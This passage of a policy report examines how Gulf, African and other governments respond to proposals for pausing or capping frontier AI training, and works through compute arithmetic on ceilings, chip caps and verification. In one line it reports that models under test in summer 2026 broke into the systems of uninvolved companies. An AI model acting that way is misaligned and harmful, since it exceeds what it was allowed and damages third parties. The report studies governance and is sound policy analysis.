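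The UAE also made a political concession for its chips, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes this as trading full technological independence for privileged access, and warns that a junior partner has little room to manoeuvre if the stronger one changes its mind. The June ban that made Anthropic switch off two models showed how suddenly Washington can change course. The UAE still moved closer to the United States. In June it joined 35 other countries in a statement on the opportunities of AI at a Washington summit on supply chains (Dubai Eye's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*). In November both the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

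The licences limit Gulf computing but do little for AI safety. American officials check who will hold the chips and whether they might reach China or Iran, but they don't check what model the holder will train or how large the training run will be. OpenAI could legally use chips in Abu Dhabi for the 2 × 10^27 FLOP run described in the first section. The Commerce Department also justified the July rule partly by the UAE's help in the war against Iran, which is unrelated to whether anyone there can control a frontier model.

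However, the system already has much of what a hardware cap would need: lists of approved holders, approvals that expire, sales records, and an American export control officer stationed in the UAE. A government that wanted to use these tools for a cap would have to persuade Washington to share them.

### What Emirati officials have said

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, opposed general rules on the technology in the months after the pause letter. "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," he told a conference in Dubai in October 2023, arguing that a self-driving car and a language model need very different rules (Cabral (2023), in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*). He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead. He called the global debate on governing AI a "non-starter" (Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned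 to lead the development of AI applications*), but also said his biggest fear was that governments would act too late.

His objection works against a single law for everything called AI. It is weaker against a compute cap, which would leave self-driving cars alone.

A month later he came closer to rejecting a pause. At a business forum in Abu Dhabi he blamed the decline of the Ottoman Empire on its refusal to adopt the printing press. He said the sultan's advisers did not know what the machine would do and advised, "let us ban it, see what happens to other societies, and then reconsider" (Hetzner (2023), in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*), which nearly describes a moratorium.

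The history is doubtful, since the historian Kathryn Schwartz has found little evidence that any sultan banned printing outright. The comparison also fits the 2023 proposals poorly, because in Al Olama's story one society gives up a technology that all the others keep using, whereas the pause letter asked the leading laboratories to stop together.

Omran Sharaf of the Emirati foreign ministry sounded more worried. He told a UN Security Council meeting convened by Britain that AI was moving at "breakneck speed" and that governments were "unable to keep up" (TRENDS MENA's *Harness AI opportunities, assess threats to peace*). Supporters of a slowdown start from the same observation, but he is not known to have called for one.

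In October 2024 Al Olama said governments must set boundaries or risk losing control of AI (Alomar, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*, 2024). That month the cabinet approved a policy that backs international rules to hold countries accountable for developing AI tools "that could cause harm or destabilization" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy*, 2024). As written, this goes further than the Call for Control, which does not make states responsible for what companies on their territory build. The cabinet did not say which tools it meant or who would hold countries accountable.

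In July 2026 the minister again called for wider access, telling the UN dialogue in Geneva that AI must be available to the many, with infrastructure spread around the world (Combs, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, 2026). He also urged governments to look at outcomes and focus less on individual models (Aletihad, *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026), but the Call his government signed two months later is about testing individual models.

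The UAE AI minister's best-known statement that autumn came on 14 October, when he said that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive weapons (Christou 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). Like the Holy See's moratorium, such an agreement would not affect a company that trains general-purpose models. No Gulf minister is known to have answered Amodei's essay or taken a position on a pause or a cap on computing power.

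### Who signed, and what it costs them

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain is known to have explained why it signed the Call for Control. The UAE's 2024 cabinet policy makes its signature unsurprising. The best evidence of Bahrain's reasons comes from the Paris meeting, which its crown prince and prime minister, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, joined by video. He called for a unified international framework to regulate, govern and develop AI, according to the Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al Khaleej.

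The UAE is not on the Paris Call's published lists, but it joined dozens of countries in a separate French declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, which The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported the next day. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not on the Call for Control's launch list or the Paris Call's lists. There is no record that either country has joined since, and neither has explained why.

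Ministers from Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among those who agreed in Seoul in 2024 to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. That text is old and vague, so it is only weak evidence for rating Saudi Arabia as "backs testing and reporting". The evidence for giving the UAE and Bahrain the same rating is stronger. No statement from Qatar on frontier limits has come to light.

Two Emirati organisations went further in Seoul than their government has. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory behind the Falcon models, signed the companies' conditional promise to halt at risk thresholds they set themselves. Neither was likely to be near such a threshold. Falcon 180B, the institute's largest model of 2023, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a twenty-fifth of the level at which South Korea's safety duties begin.

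Support for testing does not conflict with the Emirati investments, because the burden of testing falls on the developer. If OpenAI has to spend a month on outside evaluation before a release, its chips in Abu Dhabi can still be used for other customers or for the next model. Mandatory testing could even help the Emirati data centre owners, since hospitals and banks will buy more computing if they trust the models. Bahrain has less to lose than the UAE because it has no frontier project of comparable size.

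Hosting frontier computing would begin to conflict with support for controls at the next step, an agreed halt at a capability threshold. Gulf states have a financial interest in AI companies as well as in the data centres they host. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. A halt that frightened investors would therefore hurt Gulf states both as hosts and as shareholders. That may be one reason for them to prefer a text that leads only to a meeting, but no Gulf official has said so.

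### What a cap would do to a host

Stargate UAE could still be kept busy under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per training run. Its first 200 MW could complete two or three maximum-size runs a year, and the full 1 GW about twelve. The companies could use the remaining time to run models for customers, a service G42 hopes to export. Emirati developers' own training runs would not reach the ceiling for years.

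The other 4 GW would be harder to justify. The finished campus could do about sixty maximum-size training runs a year, far more than any company is likely to want, so the case for building it would rest almost entirely on demand for running models. That demand might grow enough, especially if companies made up for smaller training runs by letting their models work longer on each question. If it didn't, G42 and its partners would be left with half-empty buildings.

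A temporary pause would be cheaper. Suppose that all 400,000 chips of the 1 GW phase stood idle for six months and would otherwise have rented for four dollars an hour:

- 400,000 × $4 × 24 hours ≈ $38 million a day
- $38 million × 182 days ≈ $7 billion

This is the worst case, because a pause on training would not stop anyone from using existing models, and operators would switch most of the chips to other work.

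A cap on hardware would be much more serious, and its effect would depend on whether it applied to owners or territories. If it applied to owners, each chip that an American company put in Abu Dhabi would use up part of the company's allowance. With a limit of 500,000 new chips, a company that owned all of Stargate UAE would have only 100,000 left for everywhere else, and would face heavy pressure to build at home. If the cap applied to territories, the Gulf would need a generous formula. For example, if governments allowed 20 million chips worldwide and shared them out by economic output, the UAE, with about half a per cent of the world economy, would get 100,000. That would be enough for 250 MW, a twentieth of its planned campus.

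The eight-chip limit would bring inspectors into these sites without closing any of them. The UAE already works with American officials who check where chips go. Admitting international inspectors would be a bigger concession, because the officials redesigning the campus are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Dispersing and burying data centres is sensible protection against Iranian missiles, but it would also make it harder to detect a training run split between several sites.

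A state could in theory profit from a cap by staying outside it and hosting the training runs it banned. The Gulf states would struggle to do this while their chips come from the United States, which could stop deliveries and withdraw approvals. Any cap the United States backed would constrain the UAE and Saudi Arabia whether or not they signed it. Without US backing, the Gulf states could do little to enforce a cap, because if they expelled OpenAI, they would lose the project and the company could still train in Texas.

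An agreed ceiling with a guaranteed number of chips might even suit Saudi Arabia better than waiting for each American approval. The UAE has more to lose from such a deal, because its advantage over its neighbours is the privileged access it has negotiated. Neither government is known to have raised the idea.

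## African Union members: access first, with Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone backing oversight

The Gulf states are negotiating with Washington over hundreds of thousands of AI chips, while most African countries lack powerful AI computers even in their universities. African governments have mainly asked for more computing power. The 55-member African Union (AU) adopted an AI strategy in 2024, and most members signed a declaration on AI in 2025. No AU body or African government is known to have proposed a pause or a compute cap, but in autumn 2026 the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone signed calls for oversight of frontier AI.

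### Two continental texts

Ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra that July. Its fifteen areas of action range from schools and farming to technical standards, and none limits the training of AI models.

The ministers recommended investing in computing power and building low-emission data centres. They set no target for chips, and the actions they listed were modest, such as studying Africa's infrastructure needs and holding forums to encourage investors. They wanted African governments and companies to provide most of the money so that the continent would control its own AI, though they called the private sector's contribution so far "insignificant". They planned a regional fund that would also draw on development agencies and philanthropists.

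On safety, the ministers focused on harms that had already begun, including disinformation, fraud, illegal surveillance and cyberattacks. They took part of their list from a paper British officials published for the Bletchley summit. They also warned that AI could escalate a conflict if each side's system wrongly predicted an attack and both sides then raised their guard. Their remedies include a centre of excellence on AI safety and security and a yearly conference on the subject.

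The ministers mentioned the more extreme dangers once, when they asked the AU Commission, the union's executive, to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The Commission therefore has a mandate to speak about a slowdown, but no AU statement on the 2026 debate has come to light. The strategy suggests some practical reasons. Most international meetings on AI take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and many African governments have few specialists to send.

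The AU's human rights commission had already called on member states in 2021 to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle. The union had been more enthusiastic about AI in 2017, when, according to the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge, it expected robotics and artificial general intelligence to integrate all industries and create as much value as possible.

On 4 April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 countries, every AU member except the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, signed a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda. They promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent and affordable computing for universities and start-ups (AI Expo Africa, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They also promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic sources,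 without saying who would pay or by when.

The Kigali signers agreed that safeguards must prevent harm, and cited the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as foundations. They did not mention a limit on training or a threshold for compute or capability. They also wanted African open AI models, which developers anywhere could download and adapt.

### How little a training ceiling would touch

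The AU puts Africa's share of the world's large data centres in 2023 at 1.8 per cent. The figure comes from Data Center Map, an online directory that listed 5,364 such centres in 127 countries, so Africa had about 97. The continent has about 18 per cent of the world's people.

The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power, because a site with a few hundred servers counts as much as one with tens of thousands. African centres tend to be small, so the continent's share of capacity is probably lower than its share of sites. A common industry estimate puts it below one per cent.

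Africa's share of AI chips is harder to establish. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf. The estimate used public reports covering only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so it could have missed small African clusters, but including them would hardly change the shares.

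The best-known African project is Cassava Technologies' plan, announced in 2025, to install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then roughly 12,000 across the continent over several years. The table uses the first section's figure of 2.9 million H100 chip-days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The last row is a hypothetical case in which African governments raise the whole Kigali fund and spend a tenth of it on a single cluster, at US$45,000 a chip.

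| Cluster | Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava's first stage | 3,000 | about 2.6 years | about 26 years |
| Cassava's later plan, if all in one place | 12,000 | about 8 months | about 6.6 years |
| A tenth of the Kigali fund | 133,000 | 22 days | about 7 months |

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run would therefore not restrict Cassava's machines, and even the hypothetical cluster would take seven months to reach it. Kenya has one larger plan. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, starting at about 100 megawatts. With the newer chips assumed for the Gulf, a site of that size could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. No announcement that it has opened is known.

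The effect of a hardware cap on Africa would depend heavily on its design. An eight-chip limit would bring inspectors to Cassava's site. But if governments divided 20 million chips in proportion to economic output, as imagined for the Gulf, Africa's share of about 2.5 per cent would be 500,000 chips, some forty times Cassava's plan. Dividing them by population would give Africa 3.6 million. African states could not use that many for years, but they could perhaps lease some of their allowance to foreign companies in return for computing time, much as countries trade carbon permits. No African government is known to have suggested this, and the United States and China would probably resist a formula based on population.

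### Ramaphosa's case for outside checks

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, gave the fullest African response to the slowdown debate. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, he told the other leaders to listen to what AI developers were saying about their own systems. He cited advanced cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, mass surveillance, lost jobs and systems that people might struggle to control.

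Ramaphosa named Amodei and agreed with him that AI companies need "formal external checks, audits and government authority" (Ramaphosa, in *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*). The state news agency reported "government authority" as "government oversight" (SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)), but the official text is better evidence of what he meant. The difference matters because a government with authority over a developer could order it to stop, while one with only oversight may just be able to watch.

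He did not take up the other part of Amodei's plan, limits on the rate of progress. He said governance must advance "as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself", which governments could achieve either by regulating faster or by slowing AI down, but he proposed only better regulation.

Ramaphosa compared AI with aviation, medicines, nuclear power and finance, where outside checks are normal. Regulators in those industries also require approval in advance. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and a company needs a licence before it builds a nuclear plant. His comparison therefore supports requiring a licence before AI development, as the Future of Life Institute wanted, though he did not ask for one.

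He proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Alongside it he wanted:

- principles for meaningful human control;
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents;
- safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable;
- investment at the same time in sovereign AI for developing countries.

The third demand comes close to a system of capability thresholds, but he did not say which abilities would count or what a developer would have to do after reaching them. His proposal also came too late for the summit's declaration, which the leaders had adopted the day before.

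A BRICS mechanism might gain access to Chinese models, which neither of the autumn's joint texts offers, because China belongs to BRICS but signed neither text. It would have no such claim on American companies. Ramaphosa also supported a Chinese plan for AI cooperation within BRICS (Patel, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*). At the summit, Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI, which would help with Ramaphosa's last demand but make his third harder to enforce.

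Eight days later Ramaphosa signed the Call for Control. In *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026), South Africa's ambassador to the UN, Mxolisi Nkosi, said that even technology companies had called for slower development because of "uncontrolled models" and "rogue behaviour". He cited their call as evidence of the danger but did not endorse it. He wanted the General Assembly to commit countries to a global framework covering AI's development, use and spread. Because it would cover development, the framework could include a limit on training, but he did not propose one.

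South Africa also wanted Africans to take part in AI research and governance (Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*). Mathu Joyini, a former ambassador to the UN, thought the General Assembly had shown that the world could not wait for powerful countries to act (Joyini (2026), in *World leaders vow to tackle AI threat*). That is a reasonable argument for starting work on common standards, but not for a pause without those countries.

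### Ruto and Bio

Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the Call for Control at its launch, but no statement of his reasons has been found. His published programme in New York was mainly about investment. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) listed AI among the Kenyan interests he would promote, along with energy, manufacturing and farming. allAfrica reported on 22 September that he also met the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to discuss trade and the use of AI in health, education and financial services. He had just signed the Call, so he was evidently willing to differ from Washington on international oversight while seeking its trade.

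In his speech to the General Assembly the next day, Ruto complained of unequal power within the UN and of states that apply international law only when it suits them (allAfrica). He was speaking about the UN in general, but if he holds a new AI institution to the same standard, Kenya will want a real vote in it and rules that also apply to the countries with the leading companies.

Kenya joined international work on AI safety well before the Call. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in 2024 it was the only African founder of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members develop methods for testing advanced models. Kenyan specialists can already learn from countries that examine frontier models, so the Call's promise of access to "trusted evaluation" in every region is more useful to Kenya than to a government with no testers of its own.

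Sierra Leone was the only African government to sign the Paris Call. President Julius Maada Bio called for stronger global cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance (Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*). The Paris Call does more to strengthen cooperation than to give Africa a greater voice. Its signers want early warnings of serious incidents and recognise that the testing network can help make results "accessible to countries across different regions" (Government of the Netherlands). They don't promise African governments a say in how companies test models or what happens when a model fails.

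All three countries belong at "backs testing and reporting" on the scale in the first section. South Africa is closest to the next step because Ramaphosa has demanded stronger safeguards as AI becomes more capable.

### Nigeria, Egypt, Rwanda, Morocco and Ethiopia

These five countries signed the Kigali declaration but are not on the Call for Control's launch list or the Paris Call's published lists. There is no known official remark on a pause from any of them. That finding is provisional because it rests mainly on international texts, not on a full survey of their ministers' domestic statements.

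| Country | Other evidence | Official remark on a pause | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Signed at Bletchley; its ministers agreed in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds | None known | Backs testing and reporting, on weak evidence |
| Rwanda | Same as Nigeria; hosted the Kigali summit | None known | Backs testing and reporting, on weak evidence |
| Egypt | BRICS member, so party to its AI statements | None known | No statement found |
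| Ethiopia | BRICS member, so party to its AI statements | None known | No statement found |
| Morocco | Helped the United States sponsor the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, in 2024 | None known | No statement found |

Policy may have had little to do with why three governments signed the Call for Control in autumn 2026 and these five did not. Leaders signed it within days of its drafting, so who joined could have depended on who was invited or had time in New York. All eight governments had already endorsed the same continental plan for more computing power.

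At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked UN member states to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica (2026)). Such talks would give the AU Commission a reason to take a common position, which it has not yet done.

### Dependence and exposure

African researchers have warned for years that foreign technology could leave the continent dependent. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that AI made in the West often fits African problems badly, crowds out local products and ties the continent to Western software and infrastructure. Rachel Adams, a South African researcher who contributed to the AU strategy, argued in *The New Empire of AI* (2024) that AI is widening the gap between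 rich and poor countries. Neither work is mainly about compute caps, but their reasoning supports the objection that a cap would make this dependence permanent if it stopped African countries from building data centres while the leading companies kept theirs. India's foreign minister has raised the same worry about new divides.

Other researchers start from the harm that foreign systems can do in Africa. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu and colleagues argued that governments of countries that do not build frontier AI should take its dangers seriously, since those dangers will spread beyond the countries that do. The incidents of summer 2026 support their argument. A similar attack on a bank in Lagos or a hospital in Accra could do lasting damage, since there may be fewer people to repair it.

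That argument does not necessarily lead to a pause. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and three co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter by saying it ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules that make companies open about their data and accountable for their products. In a well-known Kenyan example of such exploitation, workers in Nairobi earned less than two dollars an hour reading violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT, and a six-month halt to training would not have raised their pay.

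More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). No African government is known to have publicly endorsed the call.

A ceiling on the largest training runs could reduce the danger from abroad and, by the arithmetic above, would leave African developers free to grow for years, so the two concerns conflict less here than they seem to. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would be harder for these developers to accept. Many of them adapt open models from American and Chinese companies because they cannot afford to train their own, so that rule would affect them long before a limit on FLOP did.

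## Why most governments stopped short of a pause or a cap

No government in the table below is known to have spoken in favour of a pause or a compute cap, and few have explained why. The last column gives the main reason each has offered for its approach to frontier AI. Most of these are reasons for wanting oversight, and they do not explain why those governments have not backed a pause or a cap. The signatures come from the lists that the President of the Republic of Finland and the Government of the Netherlands published. Both texts stayed open to new signers, so "not listed" may be out of date.

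| Government | Position on the scale | Call for Control | Paris Call | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Backs testing and reporting | Launched it | Signed | Companies say they are losing control of what they make |
| Finland | Backs testing and reporting | Launched it | Signed | People must stay in charge, through cooperation |
| France | Backs testing and reporting | Joined later | Signed, as host | The strongest models should not end up in a few hands |
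| Canada | Backs testing and reporting | Signed | Signed | The lack of global rules is an "enormous risk" |
| Japan | Backs testing and reporting | Not listed | Signed | Cyberattacks and loss of control cross borders |
| South Korea | Backs testing and reporting | Not listed | Not listed | A country that is catching up has no room to slow down |
| India | Backs testing and reporting, only just | Not listed | Not listed | India is not at the frontier |
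| Brazil | Backs testing and reporting, through a pending bill | Not listed | Not listed | A few companies hold too much power, so the UN should govern AI |
| United Arab Emirates | Backs testing and reporting | Signed | Not listed | States should answer for harmful AI tools |
| Bahrain | Backs testing and reporting | Signed | Signed | The world needs one framework for AI |
| Saudi Arabia | Backs testing and reporting, on weak evidence | Not listed | Not listed | None found |
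| Qatar | No statement found | Not listed | Not listed | None found |
| South Africa | Backs testing and reporting | Signed | Not listed | Developers' own warnings call for outside checks |
| Kenya | Backs testing and reporting | Signed | Not listed | None found |
| Sierra Leone | Backs testing and reporting | Not listed | Signed | Africa needs a greater voice in AI governance |
| Nigeria, Rwanda | Backs testing and reporting, on weak evidence | Not listed | Not listed | None found |
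| Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco | No statement found | Not listed | Not listed | None found |

Only Indian and South Korean officials have said why their own country should not slow down. Indian, BRICS and African leaders have also put access to AI first, which implies that they would resist a limit that delayed it. Analysts also suggest that states dependent on American chips and models are afraid to oppose Washington, and that governments hold back because nobody could verify a pause. No minister covered here has publicly given either reason. Admitting fear of the United States would weaken a country's position, so ministers' silence about it is poor evidence either way.

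### "Not at the frontier"

India's IT ministry put this argument most plainly, but India could continue its own research and still support a pause abroad.

India once did something similar with nuclear tests. In April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. India would not carry out its own first test for another twenty years. In 1963 more than a hundred states signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only three of them had tested a bomb, and the others signed because the fallout reached them anyway.

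Fallout from nuclear tests was already harming people, and scientists could measure it, whereas the worst dangers of frontier AI are still predictions. That difference narrowed in the summer of 2026, when models being tested broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests. Nehru's appeal also changed little at first. The test ban treaty took nine more years, and the testing powers negotiated it themselves after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. The precedent gives India good reason to speak up, but not to expect quick results.

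### Would a cap freeze the ranking?

In 1971 João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, accused the superpowers of trying to freeze the distribution of world power. His main example was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had come into force the year before. The treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but half a century later they still have the weapons. A compute cap could have the same effect if American and Chinese companies kept their models and chips while everyone else promised not to catch up.

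Whether it would depends on the ceiling, and on whether any follower is likely to reach it. Japan and South Korea are good test cases because both plan large clusters. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that builds models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea's government expects about 50,000 Nvidia chips of its own. Suppose that a Rubin chip does 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, five times the figure used earlier for the H100, and that the Korean chips do 10^15 each:

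| Cluster | Operations a second | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, 27,500 chips | 5.5 × 10^19 | 21 days | 7 months |
| South Korean government, 50,000 chips | 5 × 10^19 | 23 days | 7.6 months |

So both countries could soon reach a ceiling of 10^26, but a single run at 10^27 would take them most of a year. India could not reach either level with the chip time its national programme has allocated so far.

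A cluster's capacity is only an upper limit on what its owner will train, and the sovereign models of known size are much smaller. The Korean model A.X K1 took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate given earlier. For Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, suppose the most expensive case, in which the company used every parameter for every token, and 15 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 105 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

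The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral's Large 2, from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training on 50 trillion tokens would reach 10^26 FLOP only if the model had about 330 billion parameters in use at once, ten times as many as A.X K1.

A ceiling of 10^27 would therefore block no planned sovereign model whose size is public. A ceiling of 10^26 would not either, but it would leave little room. Mistral was within a factor of five of 10^26 in 2024, and South Korea's planned frontier project and the new European laboratory could both reach that limit, though neither has announced a training budget.

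The worse problem with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is that xAI could go on selling Grok 4, released in 2025, while no Korean company could lawfully train its equal with the same methods. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the arrangement Araújo Castro objected to. Under a ceiling of 10^27, a follower could use twice as much computing power on a run as xAI did. The leaders have probably trained larger models since, so a fair rule would have to either set the ceiling above their largest past run or make them retire the models that exceed it.

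Above that level, a limit on each run would narrow the gap. The full 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE site could do about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, seven times as many as Noetra's cluster, so without a limit its users could train a model seven times as large in the same time. A limit would make the largest legal run the same size for both, though the leaders would still be ahead because they could run more experiments and serve more customers.

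#### Better algorithms

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP two years from now would match one using nine times as much compute today. A fixed cap would therefore do little to halt progress, because developers behind the frontier could keep improving their models under it.

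Suppose instead that governments lowered the ceiling threefold every year to hold abilities steady. Starting from 10^27 FLOP:

- it would reach 10^26 after about two years;
- it would reach 1.3 × 10^25, the whole of India's allocated chip time, after about four;
- it would reach the level of A.X K1 a little over a year after that.

The freezing argument is strongest against a falling ceiling, which would eventually bind countries that were far from the frontier when they signed. Supporters of a lasting cap can't easily accept a fixed ceiling instead, because it would stop working. If AI systems speed up the research, all these dates will come sooner.

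Better methods also tend to stay secret for a while. Under a cap on computing power, the company with the best unpublished methods would have the best model, and today that would probably be an American company. Countries behind the frontier would want a rule on sharing safety-relevant methods, or at least continued access to open models.

#### A limit on hardware

A ban on adding AI chips would leave the ranking of countries by computing power almost unchanged. By the Epoch AI estimate cited for Africa, countries other than the United States and China would be left with about a tenth of the computing power in large AI clusters. If the ban came before delivery, Noetra would not get its chips. Dividing an allowance by population or economic output would help some countries that are behind, as the examples for Africa and the Gulf show, but the United States would have to accept a smaller share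 than it has now.

Even so, a frozen ranking should be compared with the one that would develop without any limit. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, aims for €30 billion (about $35 billion) over several years, a twentieth of the American figure. If spending continues in these proportions, the followers' one-tenth share will shrink. Some of them might do better under a freeze, provided that it held for the leaders too.

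### Development first

Many governments in the Global South, including India's and several in Africa, want more computing power, data and skills before they discuss limits. Their worry about delay is reasonable. A six-month pause could delay every later model by six months, and if one of those models would have helped find a malaria treatment, some people would die who could have been saved.

But most of the gains that these governments describe depend on wider use of existing models. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes this point without discussing a pause. It advises middle powers to stop trying to win a race "they were never going to win" and to compete at adapting imported frontier AI to their governments and economies. If adapting AI matters more to them than building it, they would lose little from a pause on training, because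 their ministries and hospitals will take years to absorb the models they can already buy. Brookings also notes that they can get Chinese open models close to the frontier at very low cost. Those would remain available during a pause on training unless governments also restricted their release.

A ceiling on training runs might make AI cheaper in poorer countries, because chip owners would move some chips from training to running models for customers. A hardware limit would instead raise the price of every chip hour.

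The development argument is therefore good against hardware limits but weaker against a short pause. Its strength against a permanent ceiling depends on how many useful abilities require larger training runs, which nobody knows.

### Dependence on Washington

A US directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched the models off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

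India reacted within days. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry asked in Washington for assurances of reliable access, because India wanted to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure, including in health care and farming (news agency ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, answered that the US would release models gradually to trusted partners. The Indian government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

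A government in that position has a reason not to call for a halt that the Trump administration opposes. According to Brookings, even if middle powers only tried to build more AI capacity of their own, Washington could put licence conditions on advanced chips, tighten cloud contract terms, use security ties to discourage them, or turn to the trade law behind its semiconductor tariffs.

Reuters reported in August that the State Department had also drafted a letter about Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation for AI cooperation, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers that wanted a pause. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

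Dependence can't explain everything. Twenty countries signed the Call for Control a week after Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown. They included the UAE, whose largest AI project depends on American chip approvals, and Kazakhstan, although it belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. On 25 September, Business Standard ran a headline that Trump had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a UK agency, and Britain signed the Paris Call six weeks later.

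These governments were willing to annoy Washington over testing, which places little burden on American companies. A demand to stop training would go against the main aim of US AI policy and would probably draw a harsher response. Fear of that response is a plausible reason they pressed for testing but not for a halt to training, though no known document or statement confirms it.

### Can anyone check a pause?

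Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a slowdown could not be verified. He considers the most careful version of the proposal, in which the few companies able to build the most capable systems would slow down at agreed thresholds. Each side would have to give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, he writes, but AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy. He points to China, where the chipmaker SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips despite American export controls.

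The largest training runs leave physical traces, even though data and talent are hard to inspect. On the assumptions used for the Gulf, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 80,000 new chips for 145 days, drawing 200 megawatts and using about 0.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 200,000 European homes use in a year. A state that tried to hide the run by using only 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years to finish it.

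Better algorithms make training runs easier to hide. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today with only 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips drawing 25 megawatts could do that in about six weeks. Inspectors could miss a site of that size, particularly if its owner split the work between several locations. Verification therefore looks feasible for a pause of a year or two, but much less certain for a permanent cap. It would work best if governments developed tools for checking what chips are doing while large training runs are still easy to detect.

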